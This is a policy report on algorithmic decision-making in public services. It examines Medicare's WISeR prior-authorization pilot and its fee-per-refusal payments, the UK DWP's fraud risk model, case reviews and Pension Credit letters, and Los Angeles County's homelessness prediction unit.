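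The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, assigned one technology company to each state. CMS let the companies use AI, machine learning or fixed decision rules, but the public still knows little about which of these they use, or how.

### The path of a request

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the rulebook for the companies, a doctor's office sends the company a request with the patient's medical records. The company's software and clinical staff compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules, which WISeR does not change. The company should answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.

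An approval lasts 120 days. Before refusing, the company must have a clinician confirm that the request doesn't meet the rules. It can also refuse because the request contains technical errors or too little documentation, much as Indiana closed the cases of people who were missing a document. Unlike Indiana's notices, the refusal letter must explain the decision in detail.

The doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition. A formal appeal is harder because Medicare hears appeals only against rejected bills. The doctor must first give the treatment, bill for it and have the claim denied, and someone has to cover the cost in the meantime.

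Doctors can also treat the patient without making the request. Medicare then holds the claim while the company reviews it. The doctor has 45 days to send the records, and if none arrive, Medicare denies the claim.

Doctors who submit at least ten requests and get 90% of them approved can earn an exemption from review for a year or more. Companies may set a lower threshold, and Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) announced one of 80% in Washington. An exemption also benefits the company, which no longer has to review requests that it would mostly approve and earn nothing from.

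### What a refusal earns

Medicare pays its usual claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, as a federal audit office decision published on congress.wiki (2026) explains. WISeR companies get a fee for each refusal instead:

fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is an estimate of the spending that a refusal averts. CMS takes the average amount that Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months for a visit that included the treatment, adjusts it to current prices, and leaves out the patient's share of the bill. The discount is the share of 2025 claims for the treatment that Medicare rejected as medically unnecessary, so that companies don't earn money for savings that Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier depends on a score for how accurate and prompt the company's decisions are. It is 100% for a score of 85 or more, 95% for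 60 to 84, and 90% for a lower score.

KFF puts the average price of a nerve stimulator at $17,200 in 2024, including everything else Medicare paid for at the same visit. If that is the benchmark, the discount is 5% and the company has a top quality score, a refusal counts as $16,340 in averted spending, and the company receives a quarter of that, $4,085.

| What happens to the request | What the company earns |
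|---|---|
| The company approves it | $0 |
| The company refuses it and the doctor gives up | $4,085 |
| The company refuses it, then approves a resubmission sent within 120 days | $0 |
| The company refuses it and the patient or doctor wins an appeal | $0 (CMS takes back any fee it has paid) |
| The company refuses it, then approves a new request sent after 120 days | $4,085 |

The last row follows from the guide's rule that a request sent after 120 days counts as a new one. A patient who gives up in January and gets approval in June has waited five months, but the company keeps its fee for the January refusal.

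CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the formula discourages incorrect refusals. The company can earn only one fee per patient for a given treatment, and it pays for reviewing every resubmission, so it has a reason to get the first decision right. This works if the doctor persists. But the company earns the same fee whether a doctor gives up because the refusal was correct or because the office has no time to fight it.

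The temptation to refuse a treatment depends on its price. Suppose a refusal costs the company an extra $200 in staff time. Refusing the nerve stimulator would be profitable if more than about one doctor in 20 gave up. Refusing a treatment that costs Medicare $600 would lose money even if every doctor gave up, because the fee would be only about $143. Most patients in the pilot get pain treatments, which cost less on average than stimulators, so the risk of profitable wrongful refusals is greatest for the smaller group who need expensive implants.

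The company must also recover the cost of approvals, which earn nothing. It would lose money if it approved every request, even if every decision was sound. Dutch fraud investigators were in a similar position, because they had to bring in enough money to cover their own costs.

The quality multiplier does little to offset this. The worst possible score cuts the fee for the stimulator from $4,085 to about $3,680, and a company could recover the difference with 11% more refusals that stand. CMS can impose stronger sanctions by withholding payments or removing a company from the pilot.

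Medicare Advantage insurers also gain when they refuse care, and they can keep more than a quarter of the savings. They still fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, so a financial motive doesn't have to produce mass refusals. But an insurer that refuses too much can lose members, whereas patients in a WISeR state can't choose another reviewer.

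### Refusals and delays in the first months

CMS has not published full figures on refusals. Much of what is known comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued the agency in March 2026 to obtain contracts, audits and any tests of the software's accuracy or bias. CMS has since released about 1,000 pages and is still releasing more. According to EFF, the records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved.

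In Texas, the companies' early approval rates were also lower than those of private plans. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) cites a Washington Post analysis that found 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. If both figures cover the same requests, human reviewers approved 58% of those that were not approved at first (22 of every 38). That could mean the first review was poor, or that clinicians were catching its mistakes as CMS intended. The final refusal rate of 16% was still twice that of Medicare Advantage.

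Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, told the Post's research arm that the agency expected to see "some variation" from Medicare Advantage at the outset. Doctors were new to the paperwork, and CMS had picked these services because it suspected overuse, so more refusals than average would be reasonable. Refusal rates alone can't show how many refusals were wrong. Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS in June asking for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

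The evidence of delay is stronger. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, says that the University of Washington's hospitals were waiting 15 to 20 days on average for answers in April 2026. Almost 100 of their patients were waiting for steroid injections. In a survey of 16 hospitals in the state, approval was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks.

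One of the patients in the report is Michael Edgerly, 78, a retired mailman with severe back pain. Virtix refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. In between he couldn't drive or leave the house. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but the provider refused while it was contesting the decision.

CMS's own letters support the complaints about delay, so the evidence doesn't rest only on Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot, or on hospitals, which lose income when it delays procedures. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS warned four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions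 about whether it was following the guidance.

Most of these problems look like the result of a rushed start. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog, and Zyter said its work met the deadlines from the end of February. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. It would earn nothing from those approvals under the formula. Doctors in Ohio still complained later of waiting weeks for answers.

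The released records contain much less information about the software than about the delays, and EFF says important questions about the AI systems remain. Without test results for these systems, doctors and patients cannot tell whether a delay or refusal was caused by a bad prediction, a missing page or a shortage of clinicians.

### Less treatment, but which treatment?

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used electronic health records to compare traditional Medicare patients in the six states with those elsewhere, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Wu and Meyer used the same method in Indiana.

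Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but then left out did not change significantly, so the pilot probably caused the drop, rather than some wider trend in the six states.

The effect on injections fell from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on the other services fell from 21% to 18%. Barnett, a physician, thinks doctors may be "adapting rapidly" and warns that the extra work may change little about who gets care. Delay could also explain part of the pattern. If a company held up an injection from February to April, the patient would be missing from the first quarter's count and added to the second's.

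The study measures all the care that patients did not get, including treatments that doctors never requested because of the paperwork. Companies earn no fee for these unrequested treatments, so Medicare keeps all the savings. But patients may have gone without care that met every rule, and no clinician would have looked at their cases. Neprash says the key unanswered question is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

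### The case for review

CMS has good reason to think that Medicare pays for care that patients don't need. Its application papers for the pilot cite an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending. The agency also argues that software can speed up approvals. Its *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some Medicare Advantage plans approve requests almost instantly when the coverage rules are clear.

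The most striking example is skin substitutes, on which traditional Medicare's spending rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF. The health department's inspector general raised concerns about unusual billing and several instances of fraud. Use per member also varied about twofold among the six pilot states, which suggests that some doctors overused them.

But the surge came mainly from higher prices. The average cost per treatment rose from $2,300 to $21,200, while use per member rose by 84%. Prior authorization can stop a treatment but can't lower its price. In January 2026 CMS separately set a national rate of about $127 per square centimetre, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024, and it expects this to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%.

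KFF expects WISeR to have only a modest effect in its first year because of the price cut. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of spending on the pilot's services in 2024, and the new rate will remove most of that without any review. The cut also weakens the companies' incentive to refuse skin substitutes. Before the other adjustments, a quarter of $21,200 is $5,300, which falls to about $530 after a 90% price cut.

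The best evidence that prior authorization can be worth its cost comes from Medicare's drug plans. Medicare assigns many low-income members to a default plan at random, and the plans differ in which drugs need approval. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot-Goldberg, Burn, Layton and Vabson (2023) used this random assignment to compare similar people under different rules. Requiring approval cut use of a drug by about 27%. Roughly half of the people who stopped taking it switched to a related drug, and the rest took none.

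The prior authorization rules saved about $96 in drug spending per person a year and created about $10 in paperwork costs. The researchers estimated that the savings probably exceeded what patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs they went without. Willingness to pay is a weak measure of medical value for people on low incomes, who can't pay much for any drug. Still, the result is serious evidence against the view that prior authorization is mostly wasted effort.

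The drug-plan study offers little evidence about paying AI companies by results. In the drug plans, the insurer decided in advance which drugs needed approval, while a WISeR company earns a fee on each refusal. AI might lower the $10 paperwork cost, but cheaper review also makes it easier to extend approval requirements to treatments where they save less. Unlike many drugs, an injection or an implant may have no close substitute. Where patients switch to another treatment, WISeR's formula overstates the savings, because CMS bases the fee on the full price of the refused treatment without subtracting the cost of the alternative.

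Saving on one service can also raise costs elsewhere. *Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions* looked at a drug for opioid addiction in Medicare drug plans. When plans dropped the approval requirement, their yearly drug spending rose by about $49 on the study's measure, while other health spending fell by about $479, and hospital admissions and emergency visits also fell. Addiction treatment is unusual because going without it is dangerous. But the WISeR study covers only the targeted services, so it would miss a patient who ended up in hospital or turned to opioids after losing access to an injection.

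### Congress and the plans to expand

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching WISeR before it took effect. It also found that the notice effectively gave the companies authority over certain payment decisions. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, then proposed a resolution to repeal the pilot. A motion to take it up failed in the Senate in July, 46 to 50, along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

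Republicans were less united in the House, where the Appropriations Committee they control voted in June to ban funding for WISeR. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that replaced it left the pilot running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that a House Democratic task force has already recommended ending the pilot.

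If WISeR survives, CMS may add companies, regions and services. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists possible additions that would need faster decisions, including air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. A wait of 15 to 20 days would harm a patient with a growing tumour far more than it would harm most people now in the pilot.

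## United Kingdom: one benefits department, fraud models and letters inviting claims

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used its records both to find people it pays too much and to find people it should be paying but isn't. The first effort is far larger. In the three years to March 2025, DWP staff and contractors reviewed about 1.15 million Universal Credit claims in search of wrong payments. In a 2023 trial, DWP wrote to 2,409 households inviting them to claim. Part of the fraud work relies on a machine-learned risk score, whereas the letters relied on data matching and fixed eligibility rules.

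### A risk score for advance payments

People who claim Universal Credit can ask for a repayable advance to tide them over until their first regular payment. DWP once required them to attend a meeting in person. After it began taking requests online, it suspected that about 100,000 claims in a year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million, were fraudulent, according to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026).

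DWP responded with several new controls, including a machine-learning model that screens requests. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes the process in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The model, trained on earlier claims, scores each request, and if the score is above a threshold, DWP holds the payment until a caseworker has looked at the request. DWP mixes these referrals with a randomly chosen control group and removes the scores, so caseworkers can't tell which requests the model flagged. This is a good safeguard against trusting the scores too much. The caseworker approves or rejects the request, and the result goes back into the training data.

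DWP says the model is about three times better at identifying fraud than the random control group. Its accuracy therefore depends on how common fraud is. If 2% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about 94 of every 100 people the model held up would be honest. If 20% were fraudulent, about 40 of every 100 would be.

The savings have been small. DWP estimates them at £4.4 million over the three years to March 2025. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's top official, told MPs that caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 of the requests the model flagged, a saving of roughly £630 each. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. It can't say what the model costs, because it doesn't separate that from its other spending on data analytics. It received £73 million for data and analytics over the same three years, though this must also have paid for other work, including four models still in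 development.

In 2024 DWP projected that its AI tool could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. The advances model was saving about £1.5 million a year and would take roughly a thousand years to reach that total, so the projection must have relied mostly on models DWP had not yet put into use. Schofield said the other controls had prevented much more fraud than the model. He estimated the remaining fraud in advances at between zero and £60 million in 2024–25.

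### Whom the model flags

In July 2025 DWP published its first detailed analysis of whether the model treats groups fairly. It compared how often the model flagged each group with how often caseworkers then rejected the flagged requests. The model's flags on older claimants were less likely to be right, so it was flagging them too often. The National Audit Office reports this problem for people aged 45 and over, and Trendall for those aged 35 and over.

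The model also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but caseworkers rejected the same share of flagged requests in both groups. Suppose 1,000 people from each group ask for an advance, and the model flags 20 UK nationals and 40 non-UK nationals. If caseworkers reject a quarter of the flagged requests in each group, a flag is equally reliable for both, but the model has delayed 30 honest foreign nationals and only 15 honest British ones. A higher rate of fraud among the foreign nationals could explain the difference in flags, but the honest ones would still have to wait.

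DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it, but still judged it "reasonable and proportionate". Staff make every decision, and the median delay was one day, about the same as for requests sent through other fraud checks. A day's wait is a much milder harm than a Robodebt notice or a Dutch demand for full repayment, although people who ask for an advance often have little to live on while they wait. The case for the model's benefits is weaker. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, questions whether the tool is proportionate given its small savings.

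The analysis covered only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. DWP asks claimants about the others in an optional questionnaire, but too few of those flagged had answered it for a reliable test. The model could therefore be flagging disabled people or ethnic minorities too often without DWP knowing. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. DWP has published a transparency record for the model but blanked out 17 fields because it believes the details would help fraudsters.

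### Reviewing a million claims

DWP's targeted case reviews are a much bigger operation. DWP set them up in 2022, after fraud and error in Universal Credit grew during the pandemic. The programme started with seven staff and had about 6,000 three years later, of whom about 2,600 worked for a contractor, TP (formerly Teleperformance).

Until recently these reviews involved no machine learning. Software picks most of the claims using simple rules that look for signs of error, and picks some at random. A reviewer then asks the claimant for evidence through their online account, and the claimant can lose their payments if they don't send it within two weeks. A phone interview follows. Contractors can't decide what someone is entitled to, so they pass cases that need such a decision to DWP staff.

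Someone who can't find a document in time is in a similar position to the claimants in Indiana, but DWP has added some protection. Reviewers can send reminders, pause a review if the claimant is in hospital, and phone beforehand if they think someone will struggle. For the first empirical study of the programme, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. They conclude that the programme raises significant questions about how DWP can keep the process fair. Neither their sample nor DWP's savings figures can show how often reviews go wrong.

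The reviews found a wrong payment, including underpayments, in 243,600 of 1,149,940 claims, or 21%, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). About 906,000 people had a correct claim reviewed. The share of reviews that found a mistake fell as the programme grew, from 32% in the first year to 20% in 2024–25.

DWP also checks a random sample of Universal Credit claims for its yearly statistics, and it found mistakes in 24% of them, more than that 20%. DWP replies that the two exercises aren't comparable, because the sample counts any mistake of 10p or more while the reviews look for large ones. That is fair, and according to DWP's own equality analysis, targeting finds more mistakes, by around 12 percentage points. But the programme has missed its own target for this measure every year.

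### How DWP counts a saving

DWP judges the programme mainly by how much benefit spending it saves. Suppose a reviewer finds that a claimant has been overpaid by £100 a month for ten months. DWP counts the £1,000 already overpaid, less what it doesn't expect to recover. It then adds the overpayments it estimates it has prevented, based on how long it assumes the mistake would have continued. Another 12 months would add £1,200. But if the claimant was about to report the mistake anyway, the review prevented almost no overpayments.

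Under this method, the reviews had saved £1,168 million by March 2025. DWP also publishes a lower figure of £581 million, which counts each prevented payment only when it would have fallen due, so the rest will appear in later years. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, tracks savings the same way.

The programme cost £358 million over the three years, or about £310 per review. Even on the higher figure, DWP saved a little over £3 for each £1 it spent. It had initially expected £7, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of its letter to MPs. The target has still grown from £2 billion by 2026–27 to £13.6 billion by March 2030. On the OBR's measure, the reviews had delivered 4% of that by March 2025.

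In 2023–24 DWP changed the assumptions it uses to estimate savings, including how long a mistake would have lasted, which increased the saving it records for each overpayment it finds. Part of the rise in savings from all its fraud work, from £1.35 billion in 2023–24 to £2.0 billion in 2024–25, may therefore have come from the new assumptions. DWP also counts indirect savings, such as those from people who seem to have closed their claims because it started checking them. Some of these people were presumably committing fraud, but an entitled person who gave up because of the paperwork could look the same in the figures, and DWP would then count a wrongful exclusion as a saving.

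### A model to choose the reviews

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals were right, and how the results differed between protected groups. The minister Lilian Greenwood replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Her answer does not cover the advances model, which refers requests to caseworkers rather than fraud investigators.

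Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to identify claims for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. The model is probably the one for finding fraud and error in existing claims that the National Audit Office listed as in development a year earlier.

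A good model could spare many people a pointless review, because mistakes are common enough in Universal Credit that most of the claims it flagged would contain one. DWP also has better data than Amsterdam had for Smart Check. It reviews some claims at random, not only those picked out by a rule or suspicion, so it can find out how often each group's claims are wrong. But honest claimants benefit only if DWP does fewer reviews. With thousands of reviewers and a savings target in the billions, it may prefer to do as many reviews as before and find more mistakes.

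### The Pension Credit letters

Pension Credit tops up the incomes of people over State Pension age to a guaranteed minimum. In the financial year ending in 2024, about 62% of those entitled claimed it. Up to 910,000 families did not, and missed out on as much as £2.5 billion, according to Alma Economics' *Review of the Local Authority Data-Led Benefit Take-Up Pilot in Wales* (2026).

Many of these people wrongly assume they don't qualify. In a 2012 survey of people entitled to Pension Credit but not receiving it, 65% gave this kind of reason for not claiming, and 92% said they would apply if they knew they were entitled. *Pension Credit 'Invitation to Claim' Trial* (Yates, Gifford and colleagues, 2024) describes how DWP looked for such people. Its take-up estimates come partly from a survey of less than 0.1% of pensioners, which shows roughly how many people are missing out but not who they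 are. Local councils, however, collect details of income and savings from people who claim Housing Benefit, which helps with rent, and share them with DWP. DWP applied Pension Credit's rules to these records and removed everyone already receiving the benefit, which left about 144,500 households, perhaps one in six of all those missing out.

In July 2023 DWP wrote to all 2,409 of these households in ten council areas and sent a reminder in September. It then compared them with the households it had identified elsewhere in Great Britain, which got no letter.

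| Group | Households | Claimed within about four months | Won an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 2,409 | 29.6% | 11.1% |
| No letter | about 142,000 | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Letter, refined rules | 708 | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| No letter, refined rules | about 45,400 | 6.2% | 4.6% |

The last two rows cover only the households that still seemed entitled after DWP corrected its rules. Early claims had shown that about 1,700 of the 2,409 households had not been entitled when the letters went out. The original rules had left out some income, including partners' State Pensions, workplace pensions and some benefits. They had also included people whose partners already received Pension Credit and couples with one partner too young to qualify.

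DWP pays the State Pension itself, so its own systems held some of the missing information. The same weakness causes overpayments. DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to account for claimants' income from other benefits, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

The mistaken letters did little harm to the people who got them. DWP had not approved 446 of the 713 claims when the trial ended, though some of those were still in progress. In interviews, a few people whose claims had failed were frustrated, and some had read the letter as a promise that they qualified. Others who were refused still thought the exercise was worthwhile.

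### How far to trust the result

DWP chose the ten areas to get a spread of urban and rural places across Britain, not at random, and wrote to every household it had identified in each. Pensioners there might have differed from those elsewhere in ways that affect claiming, so Yates and colleagues warn that a national mailing might not produce the same result. But under the refined rules, the share of households that claimed ranged from 25% in Pendle to 46% in Redcar and Cleveland, compared with 6.2% among those that got no letter. Differences between areas are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

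A second problem is that DWP based its refined rules partly on these same households' claims, so the 27.5% may be too favourable. But DWP approved 75% of claims from households that got no letter under the refined rules, the same share as among those that got one, which is some reassurance.

As in Pennsylvania, the mailing mostly brought in people with less to gain. It made households entitled to under £10 a week about 14 times as likely to receive an award, and those entitled to £100 or more about three times as likely. However, a small award can be worth more than its cash value because Pension Credit can also qualify people for other help, such as with glasses and dental care.

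### What the letters would cost the Treasury

The 267 successful claimants won an average of just over £46 a week, or about £0.65 million a year in total. Some would have claimed anyway. If 2.3% of the 2,409 households sent a letter would have won an award without one, the letters produced about 211 extra awards, worth £0.51 million a year. This is probably a little high, because people who claimed without a letter won £63 a week on average. Adjusting for that lowers the figure to about £0.46 million a year, or £190 per household.

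DWP's refined rules identified just under 121,000 households across Great Britain. Yates and colleagues estimate that a national mailing would lead to between 32,000 and 41,000 successful claims. At the trial's average of just under £51 a week, those claims would cost the Treasury between £84 million and £108 million a year. But these figures include people who would have claimed without a letter. Excluding them, and allowing for their larger awards, leaves an extra cost of roughly £70 million a year, plus the cost of the other help that Pension Credit brings.

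That estimate is less certain than the trial's results. Only about 46,000 of the 121,000 households were on DWP's original list. The refined rules added the other 75,000 or so, including some people in work and some with savings, and none of them got a letter in the trial. Even if they responded just as well, £70 million is under 3% of the unclaimed money. Most people who miss out on Pension Credit don't claim Housing Benefit either, so they don't appear in these records.

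### London and Wales

Councils have also paid for outreach, partly because central government pays for the extra Pension Credit. In London, the mayor funded a campaign run by Policy in Practice, a company that analyses councils' benefit records. About 28% of the households it contacted made a successful claim, almost the same share as in DWP's refined group. According to an account cited in DWP's trial report, London pensioners gained £8 million a year.

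A pilot in Wales had more modest results. The Welsh Government paid for 12 councils to use the same company's software from January 2025 to March 2026. The software combines records from Housing Benefit, Universal Credit and council tax support and lists people who seem to be missing out on support. Councils took almost five months on average to set it up, mostly because of data protection approvals. One council expected to find more than 2,000 pensioners without Pension Credit but got a list of 150 to 180.

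Councils typically contacted 100 to 250 households in each campaign, mostly by letter. According to Alma Economics, about 15% of them then gained an award, or about 20 awards per campaign. Each Pension Credit award was worth about £3,800 a year on average. These figures come from the councils, which often credited a campaign with any awards that followed at around the same time, including some to people who would have claimed anyway.

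Alma Economics also compared Pension Credit claims and awards in councils inside and outside the pilot up to November 2025, and found no visible difference. This isn't surprising, because a typical Welsh council has about 400 new awards a year and one campaign would add only 5%. Many councils had also started late, and claims take months to process.

The sharpest rise in claims came in September 2024, before the pilot. That summer, ministers had said that only pensioners on Pension Credit would keep getting help with winter fuel bills. Claims rose in both England and Wales, probably because people would lose that help if they didn't claim.

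Personal help seems to work better than letters. In one Welsh council, a full-time member of staff visited 100 households, and 24 of them claimed new benefits. Some residents suspected that the letters were scams, and others feared that replying could cost them the benefits they already had. One council stopped using brown envelopes because people associate them with debt. Councils were short mainly of staff to follow up the lists, and most had nobody doing this full-time.

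### The money side by side

| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Savings promised from fraud, error and debt work | £14.6 billion | up to the end of 2030–31 |
| Money set aside for DWP's fraud and error work | £6.7 billion | 2020–21 to 2028–29 |
| Overpayments | £9.9 billion | 2025–26 |
| Underpayments caused by claimants' own mistakes | £3.7 billion | 2025–26 |
| Pension Credit left unclaimed | up to £2.5 billion | 2023–24 |
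| Extra benefit from a national Pension Credit mailing | about £70 million | each year |

The £14.6 billion and the £13.6 billion target for case reviews overlap, so they can't be added together. Spread evenly over six years, £14.6 billion is about £2.4 billion a year, close to the amount of Pension Credit that goes unclaimed.

The two sums affect the budget in opposite ways. The government gave DWP the £6.7 billion on the understanding that it would cut benefit spending, and the OBR built the expected savings into its forecasts. A chancellor who hires fraud staff can therefore show lower forecast spending straight away, whereas a letter that leads a pensioner to claim £2,600 a year adds to spending.

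Some of the recent fall in overpayments would probably have happened without new fraud work. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Welfare trends report* (2026), the earlier rise came mainly from people who first claimed during the pandemic, when DWP had relaxed its checks. The rate then fell both because this group shrank as a share of all claimants and because of new policies.

DWP is extending its reviews to Pension Credit, which has the highest overpayment rate of any benefit, at 10% of spending. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reports that these reviews will run from 2026 to 2029. According to Beyond the Vote, DWP expects them to cost £60–70 million a year and to save between £30 million and £190 million. At the bottom of that range they would lose money. Their yearly cost is about the same as the amount of Pension Credit that pensioners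 missing out on it would receive as a result of a national mailing.

The official audit adds to the pressure to look for overpayments. The National Audit Office has qualified its opinion on DWP's accounts for 38 years running, meaning it can't confirm that all the spending followed the law. It counts overpayments and underpayments caused by officials' mistakes as irregular, but not the £3.7 billion that existing claimants miss out on through their own mistakes, because claimants have no legal right to the extra money until they report the change in their circumstances.

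This makes a big difference for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Overpayments to people who don't report that their condition has improved count against DWP in the audit, but the money missed by people who don't report that theirs has got worse does not. In 2025–26, DWP overpaid 2.3% of spending on the benefit, while claimants missed out on the equivalent of 3.3%.

The auditor has treated fraud and error above 1% of spending as serious enough to qualify DWP's accounts, but it is considering a higher threshold for the 2026–27 accounts. It now thinks DWP couldn't get below 1% without redesigning benefits or adding much heavier and costlier checks.

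## Los Angeles County: predicting who will become homeless and offering help

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit has far fewer places than there are people at risk, so it uses a machine-learned risk score to narrow down whom to call. Nobody has a right to the unit's help, whereas the pensioners who got DWP's letters had a legal right to Pension Credit if they met its conditions. A high score can lead to several thousand dollars and a case manager, rather than an investigation as in Amsterdam.

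### From county records to a phone call

The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built the model. According to *Predicting and Preventing Homelessness in Los Angeles* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2024), it uses ten years of linked records on health care, mental health care, benefits, arrests, probation and homeless services, which the lab turns into 580 variables. It covers about 100,000 people who recently used county health services and seem to have stable housing. Each person's score is their estimated chance of becoming homeless within the next 18 months, Smart Cities Dive reports.

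The lab works with anonymous records and sends the county a list ranked by risk. County staff look up the names and contact details, and remove people who have already lost their homes. They then choose people at random from the list and try to reach them by letter, phone and email.

A stranger phoned Jocelyn Escanuela, 26, to offer her $6,000 and a personal assistant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can L.A. stop homelessness before it starts?* (2025). She thought it sounded like a scam, but her family was fighting an eviction, and she had been homeless as a child. Her case manager found her a therapist, got her a debit card for groceries and advised her to move out before she had an eviction on her record. She now rents an apartment with her mother and runs a business from it. Neither she nor the unit's associate director, Dana Vanderford, knows which facts put her on the list.

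Participants get four to six months of help from a case manager with about 15 clients, and an average of $6,469 for rent, utilities, food, transport or debts, according to *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025). Including staff and other costs, the county spends about $12,300 per household and serves about 700 households a year.

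### Who would have become homeless anyway

The lab tested the model on records from 2019, before the unit existed. About 24% of the people it flagged became homeless within 18 months, compared with 7% of everyone eligible. So roughly three in four of those flagged kept their housing without the unit's help.

California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* reports that the model's list also left out 61% of the men and 62% of the women who became homeless.

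Of 100,000 eligible people, about 7,000 will become homeless, and the model's list of 10,000 will include roughly 2,400 of them. If the unit serves 700 people from that list, about 170 would have become homeless without help. Even if the help always worked, the unit would prevent only about 2% of the 7,000 cases, at a cost of about $51,000 each. If it chose 700 eligible people at random instead, it would reach about 50 who would have become homeless, and each case prevented would cost at least $175,000.

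Vanderford says about 90% of clients kept their housing or found new homes. That is weak evidence that the help works, because most clients would probably have stayed housed without it.

### What the pilot can show

Blackwell and colleagues followed 1,620 people whom the unit tried to reach between May 2022 and February 2023. The unit enrolled 335 of them, and the other 1,285 did not answer, were ineligible or said no. The researchers adjusted the second group's results for differences in age, sex, ethnicity, past homelessness, health, benefits and arrests.

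| Within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% |
| Used a shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Mental health crisis care | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Jail booking | 8.1% | 13.9% |

The lab's headline result is the 71% drop in the use of shelters and street outreach. About 6 of the 335 participants used these services, while the comparison suggests that 21 would have without the programme. The programme mainly aims to reduce a broader measure, any record of homelessness. This was only 14% lower among participants, a difference that could be due to chance.

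The adjustment can't remove every difference between people who pick up the phone and people who don't. Someone in the middle of an eviction may be harder to reach and more likely to lose their home. The enrolled group already used less crisis care and had fewer jail bookings before the programme began, so the programme may have little to do with the later gaps in either.

A second analysis partly avoids this problem. During the pilot, managers assigned people to case managers more or less at random, and some case managers were much better at enrolling people than others. Having a case manager whose enrolment rate was 13 percentage points higher raised a person's chance of enrolling by about 13 points and cut their chance of using a shelter or street outreach by 1.8 points.

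Enrolment alone may not explain a drop this large. If it did, 13 extra enrolments per 100 people would have prevented 1.8 cases, or about 14 per 100 enrolments, but only about 6 in 100 of the people who didn't enrol used these services. The better recruiters may also have been better case managers, or chance may have inflated the estimate.

The lab's randomised trial should settle much of this. Since February 2023, half of the people drawn from the list have been offered help, while the other half have heard nothing and don't know they are in a study. The lab compares everyone in the two groups, including those who never enrol. If 35% of the first group enrol and the help cuts their risk of homelessness by 4.3 percentage points, as in the pilot, the two groups will differ by only 1.5 points. To detect a difference that small, the lab needs about 1,000 enrolments and then 18 months of records.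 It expects results in 2027, so there is no randomised evidence yet that the programme prevents homelessness.

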